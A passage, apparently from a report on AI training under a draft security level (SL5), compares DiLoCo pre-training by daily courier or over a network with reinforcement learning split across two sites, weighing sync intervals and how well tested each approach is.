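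| Pre-training with DiLoCo and a daily courier | Daily, after about 8,640 steps | Not tested; the longest trials were much shorter and used tiny models |
| Pre-training with DiLoCo over a network | Every few minutes to about an hour | Well tested up to about 10 billion parameters, with one run at 72 billion |
| Reinforcement learning with the trainer at one site and generation at another | Every few minutes | In commercial use over networks; with couriers the lag would be far outside the tested range |

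A developer that had to follow the SL5 draft today could rely on only the first two rows. It would do its pre-training at one large site and use the others for everything else. Reinforcement learning at both sites is the most promising addition because it goes the least beyond what researchers have already tested. It may also become more important if developers keep moving computing power from pre-training to reinforcement learning.
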